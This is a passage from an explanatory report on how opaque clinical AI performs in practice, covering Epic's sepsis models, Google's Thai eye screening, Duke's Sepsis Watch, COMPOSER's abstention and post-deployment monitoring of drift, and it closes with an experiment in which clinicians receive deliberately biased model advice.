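Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available. Wong's team therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting these patients as missed cases lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42% (last row of the table).

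Comparing version 2's AUROCs directly with the 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading, because the earlier study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the newer ones also included many people who visited an emergency department and went home. Most of those people are easy to recognise as low risk. In Dutta's study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home, and the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

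Wong's team made a better comparison by running version 1 in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. It may have had a small advantage because only version 2 sent alerts. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, which an alert could prompt them to do. But the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals introduced version 2.

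### The burden of alerts

Even with version 2, most alerts are false. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The estimate fell to between 4 and 8 alerts when the researchers counted sepsis at any later point in the stay.

Researchers can also make a model look better or worse by choosing what to count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. They first used one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each correct one.

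The researchers then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. This is closer to what clinicians experience, since they see alerts as they arrive and do not know which score will be a patient's highest. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Dutta's team got an AUROC of 0.84 for individual scores with a locally trained model, so 0.62 may not be typical.

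Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm may silence a later alert just as sepsis is developing.

### Where the improvement came from

Version 2 is harder to interpret than version 1. It uses 66 inputs, and the effect of one can depend on the others, so an input no longer has a single weight that a doctor can question. Version 2 also performs better, which is evidence that a simpler model isn't necessarily safer.

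It is weaker evidence that complexity caused the improvement. Epic changed the model type, the sepsis definition and the training method at the same time, and Wong's team did not test a logistic regression retrained in the same way. In the study of children with sepsis, regression performed almost as well as boosted trees, so a retrained regression might have achieved much of the gain here. Local tuning was probably not the only cause, since the untuned version scored 0.86 per hospitalisation in Boston. Wong's team adds that version 2's overall performance was generally lower than that reported for newer systems such as Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER, which both use deep learning.

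Several research teams have tested version 2 using its scores and patients' records, without having to trace its decision trees, although an editorial published with the Michigan study in 2021 had warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models themselves. Epic reported that 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

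### Effects on patients

A model with poor accuracy can still help if its alerts lead staff to treat some patients sooner. MetroHealth, the Cleveland hospital system, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department of an early warning system based on Epic's model. Patients whose clinicians received the warnings got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who received usual care.

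Epic responded to Kamran's study by citing similar results from other organisations, which had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (*Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Becker's Hospital Review). Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The benefit may depend on who receives an alert and what they do next. Wong's study of version 2 did not measure whether that version's greater accuracy reduced deaths.

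## Two deep learning systems in working clinics: Thai eye screening and Sepsis Watch

The effect of a deep network also depends on what staff do with its output, and researchers have studied this in clinics for two networks. Nurses in Thailand used one, built by Google, to screen patients for diabetic eye disease. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built the other, Sepsis Watch, for its emergency department. Nobody could follow how either network reached its outputs, so both cases bear on the claim that opacity keeps experts from working with a model and correcting it.

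### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, but early treatment can save a patient's sight. Thailand's health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. The country has only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

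Before the clinics used the network, nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to an eye doctor elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for the results. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but could not tell how severe it was, and they hoped the network would help them learn. Doctors tended to dismiss the nurses' assessments ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and some nurses also wanted the network to back them up.

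In Google's laboratory tests, the network identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could return a result in under ten minutes. An earlier test on 25,326 photographs from the Thai screening programme had included only images clear enough to grade, so it could not show how often a busy clinic would produce unusable ones.

Beede's team visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. Google had trained the network on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the network rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics also had to upload each photograph to remote computers, and several had poor internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

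Nurses could retake a rejected photograph, and some tried to edit it, but they could not use their own judgement in place of the missing result. Under the study's original rules, every patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed this rule during the research so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a visit was necessary. MIT Technology Review mentions another option, training nurses to decide borderline cases themselves.

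### Rejected photographs and missed disease

When the system rejects a photograph, the nurse knows immediately that there is no result. An unnoticed error, by contrast, would send a patient with damaged eyes home with a normal result. Because nurses could see the rejections, they could complain about them, and the researchers could change the rules within months.

Rejecting a blurred photograph can still be safer than grading it. Suppose the network rejects the photographs of 20 patients, two of whom have disease that needs treatment. Referring all 20 causes 18 unnecessary trips. If the network graded the photographs anyway and missed one of the two cases, that patient would go home wrongly reassured. Which is worse depends on how hard the trip is. A patient who cannot take a day off work or has no car may never see the specialist, so a rejected photograph can also lead to a missed diagnosis.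 The published accounts do not give the number of patients this happened to.

Opacity was a minor obstacle here. If the network had shown nurses which part of a photograph was too dark or blurred, they might have retaken it more successfully. But dim rooms and slow connections would have hampered an interpretable network too. Training on photographs that reflected the varied image quality of real clinics might have helped more, and Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* lists the need for such training data among the programme's lessons.

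A separate problem was that the nurses could not overrule a rejection, because rules written by people prevented it. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the Thai programme as one of four cases to discuss an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for checking and correcting a clinical AI system. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who develops a competing system, told MIT Technology Review that doctors often disagree and that an AI tool should fit into a process where people discuss uncertain cases instead of simply rejecting them.

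The nurses also said the network let them identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients cared more about what the visit would be like than about whether a person or a computer read their photographs.

### Accuracy in the Thai clinics

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the network's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. It was published two years after the field research but enrolled its patients between December 2018 and March 2020, so the two studies overlapped. It therefore cannot show how well the clinics worked after Google had dealt with the nurses' complaints.

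The network gave its results and referral advice while patients were still at the clinic. As a precaution, regional retina specialists also read every image. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The table shows how well the network and the regional specialists detected sight-threatening disease.

| | Network | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
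| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Only the difference in sensitivity was clearly larger than chance would explain. Out of 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the network would miss about nine and the specialists about 15. These misses are the silent failures of the Thai programme. The result is good evidence that opaque networks do not inevitably fail badly outside the laboratory, although Google helped to fund the study and several Google employees took part. The study measured diagnosis and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

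The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. Someone still had to examine all of them, so faster screening alone could not relieve Thailand's shortage of specialists.

In October 2024, Google announced that it would license the network to three companies working in India and Thailand, which aimed to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. The network had by then supported more than 600,000 screenings, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, and the companies still needed local regulatory approval. Wang (2025) reports in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* that one of the companies, Perceptra, planned about a million of the screenings in Thailand. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that by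 March 2026 the total had passed one million across India, Thailand and Australia, and that patients could get a result in as little as two minutes. These figures show that clinics kept using the network, but not how many photographs it now rejects or how many referred patients receive treatment.

### How Sepsis Watch works

Google brought a finished network to Thailand and then learned how the clinics worked, whereas Duke started with a problem its own physicians had identified. A previous warning system at Duke had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve.

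When physicians proposed a new sepsis project, they told the developers that most failures came from poor follow-up, not missed diagnoses. Data from 2018 supported this. Of 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department, only 51% received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. The team therefore built a tool that predicts sepsis and tracks treatment.

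Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe the network in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The network uses inputs that stay fixed during a visit, such as age and existing illnesses, and inputs that change, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. Every hour, it produces a score between 0 and 1 for the patient's risk of meeting Duke's sepsis criteria within the next four hours.

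The model is a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the patient as new data arrive. In its simplest form, the update is

hₜ = φ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the patient's data in hour t, hₜ is the new summary and hₜ₋₁ is the previous one. W and U are tables of weights, while b and φ are a constant and a curve, as in a single neuron. The summary after ten hours has passed through this formula ten times, so a doctor cannot trace a high score back to one blood test.

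The original design also included a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates smooth curves through measurements taken at irregular times. The team left it out of the first live version to save engineering work and found that the simpler model performed almost as well.

Nurses from the rapid response team, which normally looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, connect the network to the physicians:

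1. An app on the nurse's tablet shows each emergency patient as a coloured card. A red card means a score above 60%. A black card means that a separate set of rules, which runs every five minutes, has found that the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis.
2. The nurse phones the emergency physician about each patient with a red or black card.
3. The physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis.
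4. If the answer is yes, the nurse uses the app to check that staff complete each step of the treatment.

Only 20% of red cards were correct, so a score of 60% did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The network classed about seven patients a day as high risk, which implies one or two correct warnings a day. Each false warning led to a phone call, and the team had agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour so that one nurse could handle them.

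### Building trust without explanations

Clinical leaders at Duke were willing to give up interpretability for more accurate alerts. The developers defend that choice in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020). They argue that hospitals treat sepsis in much the same way whatever its cause, so the reason for a high score would rarely change the treatment. They also argue that experts disagree about what sepsis is, which makes it unclear what a correct explanation would look like, and that doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work.

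The paper's own account weakens the comparison with laboratory tests. Doctors can trust those tests partly because regulators make sure they are reliable. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, so the hospital itself had to provide much of the assurance that the system was reliable.

Clinicians chose and reviewed the data for the Sepsis Watch network and helped set its alert threshold by checking patients' charts. For three months before the launch in November 2018, the network ran on live data, but only a few clinical experts could see its scores. The developers presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. They registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside board to monitor safety and discussed switching the system off if it did not improve care. A committee of doctors,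 nurses and managers met every month to deal with complaints.

Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a medicine label. It gave the network's AUROC as 0.882 on held-out patients and 0.943 on later emergency visits, warned against using it in intensive care, and stated that the model was not interpretable and gave no reasons for high scores. The team was less open when presenting the tool to staff, as it never used the term "artificial intelligence" and described the tool only as support for doctors and nurses.

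Sendak and Futoma's team attributes the staff's acceptance of the tool to working relationships and respect for professional discretion. Nurses could not diagnose sepsis, and physicians remained free to disagree with a score. The nurses also developed methods that nobody had planned, such as reading the patient's full record before phoning the physician so that they could answer questions.

### Interviews with nurses and physicians

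*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians two to five months after the launch. Four of the 15 had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and several of the study's co-authors were among its inventors, so the results may somewhat favour the system.

The nurses trusted the network more than the physicians did. They had seen it identify patients who later proved to have sepsis, and they found it more accurate than earlier warning scores. Physicians complained of false alarms, for example in patients with chronic lung disease. One physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Another described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when it brought no new information. Some feared a lawsuit if they decided against treatment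 and the patient then developed sepsis.

Sepsis Watch gave no reasons for its scores, so nurses could not answer when physicians asked over the phone why a patient who did not look septic had a high score. Some nurses felt uncomfortable phoning with so little information and waited until more results had reached the patient's record. That delay could use up the early warning the network was supposed to provide. An explanation might have shortened the delay, although the interviews cannot show by how much.

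Some physicians needed to know how and why the network had reached its prediction. Several asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed and the network had detected. Providing that feedback requires no interpretability. Even physicians who distrusted a score said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

Staff complaints led to changes. Nurses no longer had to call about patients whose physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. The developers also gave nurses more space for comments and made the graphs of changing risk less prominent. Clinicians could therefore help improve the system without being able to interpret the network, which counts against the strongest version of the oversight claim.

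But these changes concerned the workflow and the display. Correcting what a network has learned is harder. One physician, for example, complained that "Blood cultures seem to weigh very heavily in the algorithm." Whenever this physician ordered a culture, a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour later. The physician suspected that the score partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion of sepsis, a fault researchers had found in Epic's first model. This was a reasonable concern, since the developers had included tests and treatments among the inputs to improve performance.

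If Sepsis Watch had been a weighted sum, the physician could have looked up the weight for blood cultures and asked the developers to change it, as the engineers in New York did with the neutral cables. Because it is a neural network, someone would have to repeat the timing analysis that Kamran's team did on Epic's model, and then retrain the network without those inputs if the suspicion was right. The physician could still notice a possible fault, but the network's opacity made it harder to confirm and correct. The Duke team does not mention in its accounts whether anyone followed up this complaint.

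### The cost in staff time

Sendak and Ratliff's team estimates that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the work of many students and trainees. In the last four weeks before the launch, staff spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency department, which had had little contact before. Every nurse on the rapid response team received training in person.

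The total far exceeded the cost of an earlier project to put a linear regression model into use, which the team puts at $220,000. This comparison is weak evidence that deep learning itself is expensive, because much of the work went into live data connections, the app, training and meetings, and a simple score used in the same way would have needed most of these too. The computing hardware was ordinary. Duke has since used the same infrastructure for other projects, which spreads the cost. Hospitals without their own data scientists might have to pay more.

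### Validation at Summa Health and effects on patients

A network built around one hospital's data and habits might work badly elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, about as high as at Duke. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, notes that such consistent results across health systems remain uncommon.

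In the same study, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.177 and 0.252. So at a typical threshold, about four out of five flags would be false, much as at Duke. As with version 2 of Epic's model, the many low-risk emergency visits may have raised the AUROCs. Given the network's inputs, scores recorded after a doctor first suspected sepsis may also have raised them. Some of the network's developers co-wrote the study.

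The validation showed that the network's predictions carried over to new hospitals. Because it used past records, it could not test whether Duke's way of working, with its specially trained nurses and two years of preparation, would also carry over.

There is much less evidence about patient outcomes. The nurses believed that Sepsis Watch had improved treatment, and the Model Facts sheet describes the workflow as effective in getting staff to complete the recommended steps, but neither gives a figure for lives saved. The registered trial was designed to compare patients before and after the launch, with completion of treatment as its main outcome and deaths in hospital as a secondary one.

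Even a clear improvement in that trial would be hard to attribute to the network. The launch also gave the emergency department an extra nurse who checked on every sepsis treatment, and it made physicians think about sepsis more often. One physician said they were "just waiting for their call". A simple score with the same nursing support might have achieved much of the effect. Duke's team considered randomising patients but worried that training staff on the system would also change how they treated the comparison group. The team suggested a later trial randomising groups of patients or staff at several hospitals.

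## COMPOSER: a sepsis model that can decline to answer

COMPOSER, a deep network from the University of California San Diego, uses hospital records to predict sepsis up to 48 hours ahead. If a patient's data look too unlike the examples stored from its training, it gives no risk score and marks the case "indeterminate", much as Google's eye-screening network could reject a blurred photograph. Withholding an output for an unfamiliar or uncertain case is called abstention. It directly addresses the criticism that opaque models fail without warning, provided that the model abstains for the right patients and staff know what to do when it does.

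### From hospital record to risk score

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe four steps that the software repeats every hour:

1. **Inputs.** The network receives 34 vital signs and laboratory results, their recent trends, and six background facts such as age and time in hospital. The list contains no orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, which reduces the leakage that flattered Epic's first model. It does contain lactate results, which can still reflect a doctor's suspicion.
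2. **Missing values.** If there is no new reading, the software keeps the last one but gives it less weight as it ages. If there has never been a reading, it fills in the average.
3. **Conformal check.** The network condenses the inputs into 40 numbers and compares them with stored examples. If they match too poorly, the case is indeterminate and the process stops.
4. **Risk score.** For the remaining cases, a second small network produces a score between 0 and 1, and a high score sets off an alarm.

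The weight in the second step is

2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²δ/24))),

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the network learns for each variable. A new reading has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.88 after six hours and 0.54 after a day, while if α is 2, it falls to 0.04 after a day. The researchers wanted to use the age of a reading without letting the network learn from how often staff take measurements. Staff measure sicker patients more often, and habits differ between hospitals, so a network that relied on frequency might work badly elsewhere.

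### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that compares a new case with a set of earlier ones, called calibration cases. Developers first choose a measure of strangeness. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and two of them look at least as strange as the new patient. The p-value is

(2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

Each added 1 counts the new patient as a member of the group. With a cut-off of 0.05, the model abstains. If ten calibration cases had looked at least as strange as the new patient, the p-value would have been 0.11 and the model would have answered.

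If all 100 patients come from the same population, the new one is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking by strangeness. The method therefore refuses at most 5% of familiar patients on average. This guarantee holds however complicated the network is, and nobody has to read its weights. But it limits only unnecessary refusals and does not ensure that the model's answers are correct.

COMPOSER uses a looser rule. It keeps two "trust sets", one of examples with sepsis and one of examples without, and measures a patient's strangeness by how little their 40 numbers resemble those of the examples in a set. Its p-value leaves out the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, so the example above would give 2/99, or 0.02. A patient passes if the p-value exceeds 0.05 for either set.

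The trust sets are also not a random sample of patients. Shashikumar and colleagues picked them from the training data by limiting missing values and the network's own errors, and chose the limits that gave the best results. The 5% guarantee therefore does not apply to COMPOSER. In their tests, it marked 14% to 25% of hourly cases indeterminate.

A distribution shift breaks the textbook guarantee too, because the guarantee assumes that new patients and calibration cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. At a hospital with different patients, the method may refuse far more than 5% of them. A high refusal rate is a useful warning, but there is no proof that the method will refuse the patients whose scores would have been wrong. Someone with an unfamiliar illness and ordinary-looking readings can pass the check.

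### The development study

The study covered 515,720 patients in six groups from intensive care units and emergency departments in San Diego and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The researchers trained COMPOSER in San Diego and tested it on other patients there and at Emory. AUROCs ranged from 0.925 to 0.953. The table shows the share of hourly cases that COMPOSER marked indeterminate.

| | Without sepsis | With sepsis |
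|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

If COMPOSER declines to answer in one hour, it can still detect sepsis later, because it runs again the next hour. In a typical group, it declined in every relevant hour for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary two-layer network. For a 20-bed unit, that means about one false alarm an hour instead of six. False alarms fell by 85% in intensive care and 78% in Emory's emergency department. The two networks differed in more than the conformal check, so the study does not show how much of the reduction came from abstention. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, rose only from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care, which is hard to reconcile with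 the drop in false alarms. Removing most false alarms while keeping a similar number of correct ones should raise that share steeply.

The researchers also compared COMPOSER with the Epic model then running in San Diego. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the two had similar false alarm rates (0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour), and 36% of Epic's alarms were correct, against 21% of COMPOSER's. But COMPOSER's emergency alarms typically came an hour before clinicians suspected infection, compared with about six minutes for Epic's.

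### How clinicians respond to a refusal

Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with too many missing results might get more blood tests.

Clinicians may also misread a refusal. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. For others, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only treatment decisions where the prediction was one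 the researchers would hide.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken the refusal as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it was not. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference. Developers often evaluate abstention by assuming that clinicians who see a refusal will decide as they would without the model. That assumption did not hold in this experiment, even though the researchers used the correct diagnoses to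 choose which predictions to hide, which a hospital could not do.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert listing the main factors behind the score. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and for more than half of them selected the option to notify a doctor immediately.

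*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. A care bundle is a set of recommended steps, including prompt antibiotics, fluids and lactate tests.

| | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
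| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Completed care bundles | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths. Bundle completion was 5 percentage points above the forecast.

The forecast came from a statistical model of the earlier months that adjusted for season, crowding, age and severity of illness. Deaths fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The other 1.1 points depend on the forecast being right that deaths would otherwise have risen that winter.

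Both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Boussina and colleagues know of no other quality project at the time, but training and new attention to sepsis might have helped even without the network, as at Duke. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

As with version 2 of Epic's model, the alerts may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The departments recorded an increase from 7.2 to 7.9 sepsis patients per day after the launch. If all the extra patients were mild cases who would have survived anyway, the death rate among the rest was about 10.5%, no better than before. But patients were about equally ill at onset in both periods, and the later period fell mostly in winter, when sepsis may be more common.

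The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It tested the alert, the training and the network together, so its result does not show whether abstention helped. Still, it provides better evidence of benefit to patients than there is for Sepsis Watch, and it weakens the general claim that opaque networks fail badly in use.

### A language model for borderline scores

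Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a second precaution for borderline cases. Their new version sends an alert at once if the risk score is above 0.75, but checks the doctors' notes first if the score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Indeterminate cases are separate and never receive a score.

The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the notes for signs such as fever or jaundice but does not make the diagnosis. It answers yes or no three times for each sign, and the software takes the majority answer. A calculator then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. For each condition, it multiplies how common the condition is by how often each sign occurs in it. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Asking the language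 model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34%.

In a live test on 754 emergency visits, positive predictive value rose from 25% to 58% and sensitivity stayed at 71%. But the researchers counted correct and false alerts by different rules. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five diagnoses, while an alert for a patient without it counted as false only if sepsis came first. Nurses would receive alerts whether sepsis came first or lower in the top five, so the share of correct alerts in practice would probably be below 58%. Staff received no alerts during the test, so it could not show whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

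### Monitoring a whole deployment

Abstention applies to individual patients, but a hospital also needs to know whether a model is getting worse overall. The most direct way to find out is to compare its predictions with outcomes. Guan and colleagues propose raising an alarm when performance falls more than a set margin below its level at validation. The San Diego team checked COMPOSER's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks and had not needed to retrain it by the time of the 2024 study.

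Outcomes can be slow or expensive to obtain, because someone has to reread each scan or wait to see which patients die. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that clinicians often make these checks by hand and only sporadically, although FDA guidance stresses continuing evaluation. Label-free methods are designed to detect problems from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

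One approach tests whether recent data differ from the training data by more than chance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, applied it to a network that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, comparing the network's outputs for earlier and more recent patients. The test detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, after which the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic, but a version using 14-day windows found one in April 2020. Updating the network when the test detected a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged. The reported gain in AUROC, 0.44, is surprisingly large, because it implies that the unchanged network scored at most 0.56. Unlike detection, updating also requires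 data on patients' outcomes.

Many changes in the data do no harm, and a monitor that reacts to all of them will produce false alarms of its own. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement instead. Their program, D3M, works as follows:

1. It trains a network whose last layer has many plausible versions, much like members of a Rashomon set.
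2. On batches of familiar patients, it records how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the main prediction.
3. On a batch of new patients, it calculates the same figure and raises an alarm if the figure is higher than in, say, 95% of the familiar batches.

D3M raised few alarms on hospital records from after 2018, where accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers trained a network on adults up to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell, and both D3M and the rival methods detected it. On microscope slides from a new hospital, D3M needed only 50 images to detect the decline 99% of the time. On heart disease data, its detection rate with 50 patients was 69%, and results varied widely between runs.

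Other methods estimate accuracy directly. A calibrated model's average confidence should match its accuracy, but a shift in the data can spoil the calibration, as happened to Kopanitsa's intensive care model. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) criticises earlier estimators for relying on calibration or working for only one kind of task. It combines newer calibration and confidence methods to estimate several measures of performance.

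A hospital choosing between models may need only a ranking. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for new hospitals without labels from those hospitals. In the best case, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.943, which for six models means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Even with a correct ranking, the best model could still be too inaccurate to use.

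Opacity does little to hinder this work. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a group of monitoring models that rates confidence in a commercial brain-bleed detector case by case, without access to its internals, and tested it on 2,919 scans.

### A change that leaves the inputs normal

No label-free method can detect a change in risk that leaves the distribution of readings unchanged. Suppose that 10% of patients with certain readings used to develop sepsis, and a new strain of bacteria raises the figure to 30%. P(y|x) has changed, which Jeanselme and colleagues call concept shift, but P(x) has not. The network receives the same readings as before, so it still gives a risk of 10%. Its confidence, the disagreement between its versions and the conformal p-value also depend only on the readings, so their distributions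 stay the same. The theory behind D3M excludes this case by assuming that the same inputs have the same correct answers in training and in use.

Detecting such a change requires outcomes for at least a sample of patients, and estimates from small samples are imprecise. San Diego's emergency departments saw about 111 sepsis patients every two weeks. If the true sensitivity were 80%, chance alone would move the measured figure by up to about 7 percentage points in either direction in most two-week checks. A fall to 60% would be clear at the first check, but a fall to 75% could take months to confirm.

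## Experiments on clinicians who receive AI advice

Monitoring can reveal that a model is getting worse overall, but the clinician who reads an output is usually the one who has to notice that it is wrong for a particular patient. Several research teams have tested how well clinicians do this by deliberately giving them wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues, who later ran the experiment on hidden predictions, published one of these tests in *JAMA* in 2023.

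### Biased advice with and without heat maps

The experiment involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Two cases came without AI advice, and on these the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Another six came with a model's ratings of the same three diagnoses, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

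The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each rating. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did almost four times as much harm as the ordinary model did good. On these figures, ratings without heat maps would stop being useful if about one in five came from a biased model.

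Clinicians had a fair chance to notice the bias, because the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet with the heat maps they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could be chance. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heat maps might help more than this experiment could detect. The experiment is still good evidence that heat maps are not a dependable safeguard. It does not show how clinicians would have done with an interpretable model, because the researchers did not test one.

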